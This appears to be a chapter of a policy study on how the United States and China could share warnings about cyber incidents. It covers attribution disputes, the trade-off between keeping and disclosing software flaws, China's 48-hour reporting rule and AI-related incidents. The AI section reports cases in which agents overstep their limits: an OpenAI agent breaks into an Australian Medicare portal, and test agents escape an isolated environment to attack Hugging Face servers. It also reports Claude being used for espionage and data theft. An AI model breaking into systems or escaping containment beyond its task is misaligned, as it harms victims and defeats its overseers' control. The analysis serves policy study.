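The accusation resembles the American case on Volt Typhoon. Each government says the other broke into a system that banks, power stations or telephones depend on. Each infers, partly from the choice of target, that the other might want to cause disruption as well as gather information. Each also asks the public to trust an intelligence service about who did it. The American agencies published far more that outsiders could use, including indicators of compromise and a full description of methods, but they were no more open about how they had identified who the hackers worked for.

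China used to make few accusations of this kind. Levite and colleagues report that Chinese experts explained this partly by China's weaker ability to trace attacks and its reluctance to make claims it could not support. By 2022, Chinese agencies and companies had begun to blame the United States publicly (Lu, *Rules of virtual engagement*). By April 2025, the police in Harbin had put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). This was much the same as the American practice Lu had objected to, in which prosecutors applied criminal law to intelligence gathering.

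Levite and colleagues had hoped that better attribution on both sides would lead to more useful talks about specific cases. Beijing now makes detailed accusations too, but the two governments moved no closer to agreeing on what had happened in the Volt Typhoon and time centre cases.

### Whether better proof would lead to sharing

If the Chinese government ordered the Volt Typhoon intrusions, it knows more about them than the Americans do. Beijing would learn from a complete file of American evidence which footholds the Americans had found, and perhaps how, but the file would not make either government more willing to exchange information about the case. Publishing some of the evidence might persuade other countries to join in sanctions or public criticism, which is a good reason to do it.

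Likewise, if the NSA broke into the time centre, it would learn from Chinese evidence only how much China had discovered.

Better proof could matter when a government does not know what its own people have done. A provincial bureau or a contractor might have broken into the blood-supply company without permission. Levite and colleagues distinguish deliberate government policy from the work of an overzealous or corrupt agency, and American evidence might help Beijing tell which it was. Goldsmith similarly interprets the 2014 indictment as having helped Xi control unauthorised hacking by exposing it. But Washington would have to send the evidence without knowing whom in the Chinese government it could trust.

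Proof would probably help most in criminal cases. If a gang in Guangdong encrypted the company's servers for ransom, Chinese police might need convincing that the suspects were in China and had received the payments. American investigators could often show this with ordinary police evidence, such as payment records and server logs, which they can share more easily than intelligence from a secret source. The talks of 2015 to 2017 also seem to have achieved the most in criminal cases.

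When nobody knows who is responsible, the hospitals cannot wait to find out. The two governments do not need to agree on who it was to send or use a warning.

The Volt Typhoon dispute is a small example of technical information reaching China without agreement on who was responsible. CVERC could download the fingerprints because Microsoft and the allied governments had published them. CVERC used them to argue that China was innocent, but a Chinese power company could have used the same fingerprints to search its own network.

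Attribution is a serious barrier to punishing an attacker or judging whether a government has broken a promise, but it is probably not the main barrier to sharing warnings. In the cases that most divide the two governments, both may already know who was responsible. In many other cases, the people who need a warning don't need to know. An accusation can still do damage. China suspended the first working group in 2014 in response to a public charge, and stronger evidence might have made China angrier.

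### An independent investigator

Some scholars want an international body to judge who was responsible. Lu proposes a system for public attribution within the United Nations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He thinks it could combine expertise from many countries and make accusations more legitimate. Scott Collard, the naval officer who wrote about incidents at sea, suggests that global institutions and courts should enforce a process for raising cyber disputes. The process might begin with consultations in which nobody passes judgment, as World Trade Organization disputes do.

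A neutral body of this kind could have tested CVERC's technical claim about Dark Power by examining whether the five addresses distinguished one group from another. It could also have asked the Ministry of State Security for samples of the 42 tools. Governments without large intelligence services would then have had better evidence than two competing sets of press releases.

Investigators would have much more trouble identifying who gave the orders. Levite and colleagues stress that a formal mechanism would be hard to create when states will reveal only technical evidence. In the Volt Typhoon case, investigators would have to rely mainly on the traces the intruders left, and the intruders had worked hard to leave few. They might well report that the evidence was inconclusive, and Beijing could then claim that the report cleared China. Nuclear inspectors can visit a known building and measure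 the material inside, but the decisive evidence in a cyber case may be a message on a computer in an intelligence ministry, and neither government is likely to let an inspector look for it.

A more modest reform would be for accusers to explain their accusations better. The European think tank interface recommends that governments describe why an operation was significant and irresponsible, and support the attribution, while withholding what they must. This would have answered part of CVERC's complaint against Microsoft and CISA. Levite and colleagues suggest that Washington could instead announce that it knows which state was responsible, without naming it. That would be less humiliating for Beijing, although newspapers would probably name the state soon afterward.

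### Notices without blame

A government could instead report an incident without naming a culprit, as Elmgren and Koh propose for AI incidents. This would suit many cyber incidents too. A notice about the blood-ordering software could give the time of the failure, the hospitals affected and the fix, and state that the cause was unknown. Either government could acknowledge such a notice without accepting an accusation.

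Omitting blame puts defenders at a disadvantage. Levite and colleagues' volume explains that identifying an attacker can help defenders predict its next targets, and that naming a hostile state can persuade organisations to spend more on security and get more people to notice a technical warning. A small water utility might ignore an intruder who logs in twice a year and steals only passwords, but it would be less likely to do so after reading that the intrusion was part of China's preparations for war.

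But a notice can keep much of this value by describing what the intruders do. The most useful information CISA gave the water utility was that the group returns for years, uses real employees' passwords and looks for a route to the control equipment. All of that would still be useful if CISA deleted every reference to China.

Some facts will sound like an accusation even if the notice leaves the line for the culprit blank. If the American notice about the blood-supply company included the address of the server in Guangdong, Chinese officials might read it as a charge against them. The sender could add that a server's location usually does not show who was using it. Or it could send only the fix, which would protect the hospitals from the same flaw but give Chinese police nothing to investigate.

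## Whether a warning can be given without revealing a source or supplying a weapon

A notice that blames no one can still harm the government that sends it. The notice may reveal how the sender learned of the danger, or describe a flaw that the recipient's hackers can use before the product's maker fixes it.

### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson's draft chapter on how states handle evidence of each other's rule-breaking, defines information as sensitive if its wide release would let others change their behaviour in harmful ways. A government with sensitive evidence against another state faces a "disclosure dilemma", because releasing the evidence would help expose the violator but also help the violator avoid the method that caught it. In 1978, for example, American officials had clear indications that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear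 weapons programme. They withheld the evidence, though they recognised that publishing it would help other countries act.

In 1962 Washington released its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, to great diplomatic effect. The next year the director of central intelligence circulated an assessment that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

There is no dilemma if the violator cannot adapt, already knows about the method, or will soon find out anyway. Carnegie and Carson apply the same reasoning to companies' trade secrets.

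Governments often try to escape the dilemma by "scrubbing" the evidence, removing the sensitive details and releasing only the conclusion. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails. The recipients may have too little detail to act on, and they cannot check a claim made by a government with a stake in the outcome. Telling only close allies protects the secret, but those allies are often not the governments that need persuading.

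Carnegie and Carson propose that governments show raw intelligence to a few vetted staff at an international body. The staff store it securely, check whether it is sound, and publish only their conclusions. The body needs good security and a reputation for impartiality. Carnegie and Carson tested the idea on nuclear cases in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). According to a summary by PoliSciData, members shared more intelligence after the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

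This solution would work less well between the United States and China, because a nuclear inspectorate keeps the evidence from the suspected state, while the recipient of a cyber warning may be the suspected state. An international organisation might also fail to keep the evidence secure. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He still found the system useful because it kept most other governments out, but the United States and China would mainly want to keep their secrets from each other.

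However, a warning often remains more useful than an accusation after details that could reveal a source are removed. If Washington says that a Chinese ministry broke into the hypothetical blood-supply company, people will want to see the evidence. But a technician in Guangzhou who is told that the company's remote-access equipment has a flaw, and that the maker has released a fix, can check the equipment and install the fix without knowing how Washington learned of the flaw. The technician needs the product's name and the fix, neither of which necessarily reveals a source.

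### Keeping a flaw or getting it fixed

Suppose the NSA discovers the flaw in the remote-access equipment before any intruder uses it. The agency could tell the maker, whose fix would protect hospitals in both Ohio and Guangdong. Or it could keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on Chinese networks that run the same equipment. If it tells the maker, it cannot keep spying this way for long, because the maker will normally send the fix to every customer.

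A simple rule for this choice is to disclose the flaw if

pL > V + qM

Here p is the chance that the rival finds the same flaw, L is the loss if it does, and V is the flaw's value for the agency's own spying. If the agency discloses the flaw, q is the chance that a recipient exploits it before the maker repairs it, and M is the resulting loss.

With invented numbers, let L = 100, V = 5, q = 0.1 and M = 20. The right-hand side is then 5 + (0.1 × 20) = 7. If p is 0.06, the expected loss from staying silent is 6, and the agency should keep the flaw secret. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 50, and it should disclose the flaw. The decision changes when p passes 0.07, even if the two governments trust each other no more.

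A fuller model, from Moore, Friedman and Procaccia's 2010 paper *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, also accounts for what the rival will do. Two states depend on the same software, and a state that finds a flaw can either have it fixed or stockpile it for a future attack. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If either has it fixed, both get 0. While the flaw remains unfixed, both also bear a "social cost" of between 0 and 1, because criminals can use it too. Neither state knows whether the other has already found the flaw.

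In this model, a world in which both states always get flaws fixed is unstable unless the social cost is at its maximum of 1. If China reported every flaw it found, an American agency that came across an unfixed flaw could infer that China had not found it yet. At worst, China would find the flaw later and have it fixed, so the agency would be tempted to keep it secret. China would face the same temptation if the United States reported everything.

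Whether both states stockpile depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, r, which is the chance that the second state also finds a flaw. A secret flaw is worth less if the rival probably has it too. For evenly matched states, the model's payoffs imply that both can settle into stockpiling as long as the social cost is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). That limit is about 0.82 at a rediscovery rate of 10%, so the two states would tolerate a great deal of crime to keep their flaws. It falls to 0.33 at 50% and to about 0.05 at 90%.

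In reports to Microsoft from 2002 to 2004, people rediscovered about 8% of flaws before the company made them public. This was the best figure available when Moore and colleagues wrote, and because it was low, the model predicted aggressive stockpiling of flaws in Windows.

The model assumes that attacks always succeed and that makers fix flaws immediately. The second assumption matters more here, because a recipient may have weeks to exploit a flaw before the maker fixes it. The term qM in the simple rule allows for this. The model also covers only telling the maker, which is easier than telling a rival. A government that will not tell an American manufacturer about a flaw is unlikely to tell CNCERT/CC.

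### Whether AI makes rediscovery more likely

AI tools now find flaws much faster than people did. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, reports that the company and about 50 partners had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws at more than ten times their previous rate. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month across the software industry doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws that AI discovered could let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer.

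Chinese companies have similar tools. In June the security company 360 announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The model beat leading American models on one test of finding flaws but did less well on other security and coding tests.

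Two countries that each find more flaws may still find mostly different ones. Suppose a browser contains 10,000 flaws and each country finds 300 of them at random. The two lists would share only about nine, so p would be 0.03. If each country found 5,000, about half of each list would be on the other, and p would be 0.5. The overlap would be greater if American and Chinese models tended to find the same kinds of mistake, which seems likely when they examine the same public code. The published totals don't show how much the lists overlap, but a direct test would compare the flaws that the two countries' models find in the same program.

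AI affects the other terms too. V should fall, because a flaw is worth less for spying if the software's maker will probably find it with AI within months. But q may rise, because AI can help turn a description of a flaw into a working attack while human developers struggle to keep up with repairs. In the invented example, disclosure would still be the better choice at p = 0.5 even if a recipient were certain to exploit the flaw first, since the right-hand side would rise only to 25. L could also fall if a rival already holds thousands of other flaws, because fixing this one would do less to keep it out.

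AI therefore probably strengthens the case for getting flaws fixed, though by less than the jump from 6 to 50 suggests. The balance of capability between the two countries also matters. In Moore and colleagues' model, the less capable state is the first to prefer repair as the social cost rises, and stockpiling is most likely when the two are evenly matched. Chinese officials have reason to feel behind. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes their private fear of an American model that China cannot access. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the intelligence chief, wrote in September of "vulnerability industrialization" and named Mythos and an OpenAI model, though he did not allege that anyone had used either against China. If Chinese models catch up, China may become less interested in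 repairing flaws and more interested in stockpiling them.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. According to SESEC, a European standards project in China, the ministry asks for each product's name, model and version, the technical characteristics of the flaw, and the harm it could do. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the 48-hour requirement as current law that also covers network operators.

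The most detailed study of the system is *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Cary and Del Rosso say the rule covers foreign companies that do business in China, and flaws in products that a company uses but doesn't make. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after it failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program.

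The rule makes it hard to tell a maker about a flaw without also telling the Chinese government. Suppose the NSA reports the flaw in the remote-access equipment to its American maker, which also sells in Guangdong. If the maker needs two weeks to prepare a fix, the ministry could have the details for about 12 days before customers can protect themselves.

Cary and Del Rosso found that that ministry must pass reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, which runs its own vulnerability database. Organisations with access to CNCERT/CC's database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a company that has worked for the PLA. An American warning sent to CNCERT/CC could therefore reach Chinese intelligence, as people who stress rivalry fear.

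The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database, which 151 companies supported in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from its membership requirements that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and report at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. They think the ministry almost certainly evaluates the flaws for use in attacks. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the US congressional advisory commission USCC, finds that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

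The main evidence of misuse is delayed publication. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, analysed when this database published flaws and concluded that the ministry had probably held back serious ones so its hackers could use them first. Cary and Del Rosso say the ministry would publish a flaw once someone else had made it public. A delay alone could be innocent, for example if a serious flaw took longer to check. But Recorded Future then accused China of altering the public record to hide the pattern, and the database's monthly reports now go back only to November 2017, the month the company published its analysis.

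There is less direct evidence about the 2021 rule. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and it considered the rule a likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Their findings are strong evidence that China's intelligence service can see the reports, but weaker evidence about how often it uses them.

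China presents the rules as a way to protect users. In *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Mok (2021) says they aim to make companies fix flaws promptly and help customers take precautions. They also encourage companies to reward people who report flaws, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The ban on publishing a flaw before a fix is ready, unless the maker and the ministry agree, resembles normal practice elsewhere.

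This defence has some merit. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm whether Chinese security companies can see all the reports, but they say that companies with that access could start blocking attacks before a fix exists. American security companies usually learn of a flaw only when someone publishes it or when they see an attack on a customer. One of the Chinese databases also offers developers help fixing flaws.

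But other evidence suggests that repair is not the main purpose. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year, but it published only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to the Chinese ministry, but the ministry did not tell it about flaws that others had found in them. If the main purpose were repair, the ministry should tell the manufacturer among the first.

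### Flaws that the United States keeps

The US government also keeps some flaws secret. It decides which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. When an agency discovers a flaw that is not public, officials from intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury consider whether to tell the maker. The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an overriding reason to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The officials must consider how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it, much as in the simple rule above.

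Outsiders cannot check most of these decisions or be sure that the government will keep its secrets safe. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals in Britain, used one of the leaked NSA tools. A rival can therefore learn of a flaw through a leak, even if it never rediscovers the flaw itself.

The American and Chinese systems differ mainly in what companies have to hand over. Cary and Del Rosso point out that no one can force an American company or researcher to submit flaws to the organisations that catalogue them. A Chinese company that tells an American manufacturer about a flaw is therefore not automatically telling the NSA. But Chinese officials have little reason to believe that Washington wants flaws only for defence. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes another Atlantic Council report, which suggests that the United States needs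 to get better at developing attacks if it wants to keep up.

### Microsoft's early warnings

For years Microsoft shared details of unfixed flaws in its products with Chinese companies through its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies around the world early descriptions so that they can prepare protections for their customers. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a company in Hangzhou for breaking its confidentiality agreement, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Even so, about a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme in 2025.

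That July, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organisations. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July or earlier and names two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. Beijing denied involvement in hacking. Microsoft investigated whether someone in the early-warning programme had leaked the flaws. The timing fits a leak, but the hackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned of them elsewhere.

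Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft then limited the early warnings it gives companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". Chinese members no longer get sample code that demonstrates a flaw. They instead receive a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

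Microsoft's restriction makes a warning less likely to help an attacker, but also less useful to defenders. A security company in Guangzhou could once prepare protections for a hospital before Microsoft released a fix. Now it starts on the day of the release, when attackers can also begin studying what the fix changed. A Chinese company cannot regain full access through good behaviour, because the restriction depends on Chinese law.

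The programme is evidence that rivals can sometimes share sensitive information, since it continued for about 13 years after the Hangzhou company was expelled, until the SharePoint attacks.

 But its members were companies, which Microsoft could expel for breaking a contract. Neither government could do that to the other.

### Who hears about flaws that AI finds

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy does not obviously exclude Chinese developers. It commits Anthropic to notifying makers and maintainers as soon as possible, unless Anthropic finds a compelling security reason to do otherwise. A law that gives a government the details within 48 hours might count as such a reason, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has ever treated it as one.

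Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, according to its public tally (Anthropic, 2026). These totals do not show how many of the projects, if any, Chinese developers run. Chinese users still benefit when a maintainer fixes a program, because anyone can download the new version. But by that date Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

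Chinese companies seem much less likely to get the tool itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners, but no Chinese company. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations after working with the US government, among others (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Babu's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that partners may pass their findings to other companies, government agencies and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure norms. An American partner could therefore warn a Chinese manufacturer, but there is no public record of one doing so.

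American developers have the same question about Zhipu. Its model found flaws in operating systems and browser engines, which people in both countries use. It is unclear how many of the 2,436 flaws Zhipu reported to the people who could fix them, or whether the Chinese government received the list first.

### Warnings that reveal less

The safest technical warning points to a fix that the product's maker has already released. It gives an attacker little that they could not get from the fix itself. It still has some value, because many organisations are slow to install updates and hackers often attack them soon after a fix appears.

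Before a fix exists, a government could recommend a precaution without describing the flaw. It might tell hospitals to disconnect a particular remote-access product from the internet until Friday. A hostile reader would then know which product to examine, and might find the flaw quickly with an AI tool. The warning makes sense only if the hospitals can disconnect the product before attackers exploit the flaw.

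AI may make it easier to hide a source. Suppose the NSA learned of the flaw by reading a Chinese officer's messages. It could ask a company to scan the equipment with an AI tool and, if the tool found the flaw, let the company report it to the maker in the usual way. When such tools find thousands of flaws a month, one more report would attract little attention. The officer might still wonder about the timing, but he could plausibly attribute the report to a routine scan rather than to someone reading his messages.

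## Whether AI incidents raise the same problems

AI systems can find flaws for people to repair or exploit, but they can also break into networks themselves, sometimes without being told to. Thieves can steal or copy the systems, and the systems' mistakes can lead armed forces to pursue another country's ship. AI incidents fall roughly into four kinds: misuse by a state, misuse by criminals, theft of a model, and accidents in which a system acts outside its instructions. Attribution, espionage and distrust affect each kind differently.

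### Misuse by a state

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model Claude for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

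Anthropic investigated for ten days, during which it banned the accounts it identified, informed affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The report it published in November mentions no message to Beijing. The rivalry argument applies fully here, and a message would have made little sense, because if Anthropic was right, part of the Chinese government already knew about the operation and would have learned only what Anthropic had detected.

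Attribution was somewhat easier than usual. Investigators of an ordinary intrusion start with traces on the victim's machines and often need a spy to see the attackers' side. Anthropic could see that side because the attackers were giving instructions to its product, so it could describe the operation in detail without exposing a secret source. But it did not explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. CVERC criticized Microsoft's report on Volt Typhoon for the same omission, and Beijing could make the same criticism of Anthropic.

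A developer can see this only when attackers use its own service. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), an article from the American think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic caught the operation only because it took place on Anthropic's platform. The US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Hackers who download a model and run it on their own computers leave no record with its developer, so investigators have to work from the usual traces of an attack.

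### Misuse by criminals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of data thieves whom the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. They used Claude to take more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. They also reached an airline's systems, which held the records of tens of millions of passengers. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it considered this appropriate. It disclosed the activity publicly in September 2026, up to nine months after it occurred.

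Both governments want to stop this sort of crime. If the thieves had robbed a Chinese airline, an American notice could have helped the airline without alerting a Chinese ministry.

But AI makes it harder to be sure that a case is criminal. Skilled, patient work used to suggest a government attacker. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible, because one person with an AI system can run a campaign that recently needed a team of specialists. Account records can mislead investigators too. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks attacking other organisations using access to an AI service stolen from one victim, so the service's records would at first have pointed to that victim.

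A ransom demand makes a criminal motive much more likely, but it may come weeks after the break-in. Until then, an American official who cannot tell whether a criminal gang or the Chinese government was responsible has a reason not to share information about it with China.

Officials have doubts about sharing information even when they know that criminals are responsible. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 participants played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. One of the main debates was whether to keep threat intelligence among trusted partners or share it widely, including with potential adversaries.

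In the second half of each exercise, a rival developer released an equally capable model with few safety constraints for anyone to download. The governments then lost the leverage they had over the first developer. If criminals used such a model against hospitals in Ohio and Guangdong, neither government could get a list of suspicious accounts from the model's developer.

### Theft and copying of models

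Stealing a model is different from copying it through distillation. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, so someone who steals them has the model itself. In distillation, a company sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This produces an imitation, and the original's weights never leave its developer's computers.

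The American accusation of September 2026 concerned distillation. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies say these companies have made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was making them. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale here, the evasion of geographic restrictions, and breaches of the American developers' terms of use.

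The agencies announced this to everyone at once, in an advisory marked "clear" under the Traffic Light Protocol. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that Chinese AI had advanced through China's own scientific efforts, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu.

American developers can see the requests, so they have a fair chance of working out which company sent them. The Chinese government's role is harder to show. The advisory says only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered it. Better evidence might help if Beijing wanted to restrain the companies, but it has little reason to, since the copying makes Chinese models better and cheaper.

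The evidence is also sensitive. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. If Washington explained in detail how American developers recognise distillation, the companies could use the explanation to avoid detection.

The theft of an AI model's weights would raise the same problems more severely. The main exception would be if terrorists or criminals stole a model that could help them make a biological weapon. Both governments would then want a warning, but Washington would first have to be confident that the thieves were not working for China.

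### Accidents

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. This one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

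Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

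Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He had raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned the company's delay (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026).

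OpenAI took 83 days to warn the agency. For up to 54 of those days it may not have known that anything had happened, and it then waited another 29. Rivalry between governments probably had nothing to do with the delay, since Australia is an American ally and OpenAI offered to brief the agency and provide evidence. The delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done, its slow decision to report it, and an inbox that staff checked once a day. A channel between Washington and Beijing could have the same weaknesses even if the two governments trusted each other.

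An accident similar to the Medicare breach happened at OpenAI. Huxiu reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI test agents escaped from an isolated test environment. They attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained private data. OpenAI later published a 37-page report.

A different sort of accident nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and Schuler (2026) summarises its account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding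 as a standard intelligence report, which made it look like ordinary, reliable work. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The chatbot answered a question wrongly, and people nearly acted on the answer. Unlike OpenAI's agent, it did not act outside its instructions. One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). That may be an exaggeration. All the published accounts depend on CNN's four sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

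There is no sign that Washington told Beijing. Huxiu reports that when reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the ship, a spokesperson said they were not aware of the situation. That is a common diplomatic reply, so it is only weak evidence that Beijing had heard nothing.

Attribution was not an obstacle in this case, because the US military knew whose mistake it was. But the chatbot had reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other electronic signals), so a full explanation could have shown China what the United States could intercept. It would also have been embarrassing, and the military could easily have decided there was nothing to report because nobody had boarded the ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have urgently needed to know that the cause was a mistake.

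### Why Beijing might not believe an honest notice

A government that explains an accident also has to persuade the other government that it was an accident. Suppose an American company asks an AI agent to compare how hospitals order blood, and the agent breaks into a health network in Guangdong. Chinese engineers find the agent and estimate a 90% chance that the break-in was an American state operation and a 10% chance that it was an accident.

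Washington then sends a notice calling the intrusion an accident. Chinese analysts believe that Washington would send such a notice in 80% of real accidents, but also in 30% of deliberate operations, as a cover story. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much a notice can change the analysts' assessment.

Out of 1,000 such discoveries, 900 would be operations and 100 would be accidents. Washington would claim an accident in 270 of the operations and 80 of the accidents. Because 270 of those 350 notices would be false, a notice would lower China's suspicion only from 90% to about 77%. Silence would raise it to about 97%, because Washington would stay silent in 630 operations and 20 accidents.

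Now suppose the notice arrives before Chinese engineers find the agent and includes logs of the agent's actions. Washington still sends such a notice in 80 of the 100 accidents, but it could produce one as cover in only 2% of operations, or 18 of the 900. China's estimate of the chance that the notice is cover for an operation then falls to 18 in 98, or about 18%.

The early notice is more convincing because a government would rarely send one during a real operation. Revealing the agent before anyone found it would make the government lose the access it had gained. The logs may add less than the timing does, because a spy agency would also have logs of its own operation and could edit them. Huxiu contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose warheads can be counted by inspectors and satellites. AI companies keep their models' weights and code secret, so outsiders have to rely on the responsible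 party's account of an accident. Logs would be better evidence if someone outside the sender's control had stored them from the start.

The example optimistically assumes that Washington could send an early notice with logs in 80% of accidents. OpenAI may have been unaware of the Medicare breach for weeks. If Washington could send such a notice in only 10% of accidents, sending one would reduce China's suspicion only to about 64%. Washington would have to be able to send one in at least 18% of accidents to bring suspicion down to 50%. Companies would have to find their own accidents quickly before a government could use speed to show good faith.

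Past lies also make later notices less convincing. If Beijing caught Washington passing off one operation as an accident, Chinese analysts might raise their estimate of false notices from 30% to 60%. An ordinary notice would then lower their suspicion only to about 87%.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He worries that either could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

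### What a useful report gives away

OpenAI's email to Services Australia is a good example of a notice that helps the victim. It explained in general terms how the model had got into the server and what data the model had read, and said that OpenAI had found no deleted data or continuing access. The agency could use this to look for damage and repair the flaw without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model.

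A Chinese ministry would want more detail, because it would also be deciding whether to believe the notice, but each added detail would reveal something sensitive.

| Information | Why the recipient needs it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the incident and systems affected | To find the activity and check for damage | Little, apart from how quickly the sender noticed |
| Whether the system is still active and how to block it | To prevent further harm | How to block the sender's other systems |
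| The flaw it used | To close the flaw | A way into other networks that have the same flaw |
| The task that people gave it | To judge whether the intrusion was an accident | A company's research plans or a government's interests |
| Logs of its actions | To check the sender's explanation | What the model can do and where it fails |
| Safeguards that failed or were missing | To judge whether it could happen again | How to get past the same safeguards elsewhere |

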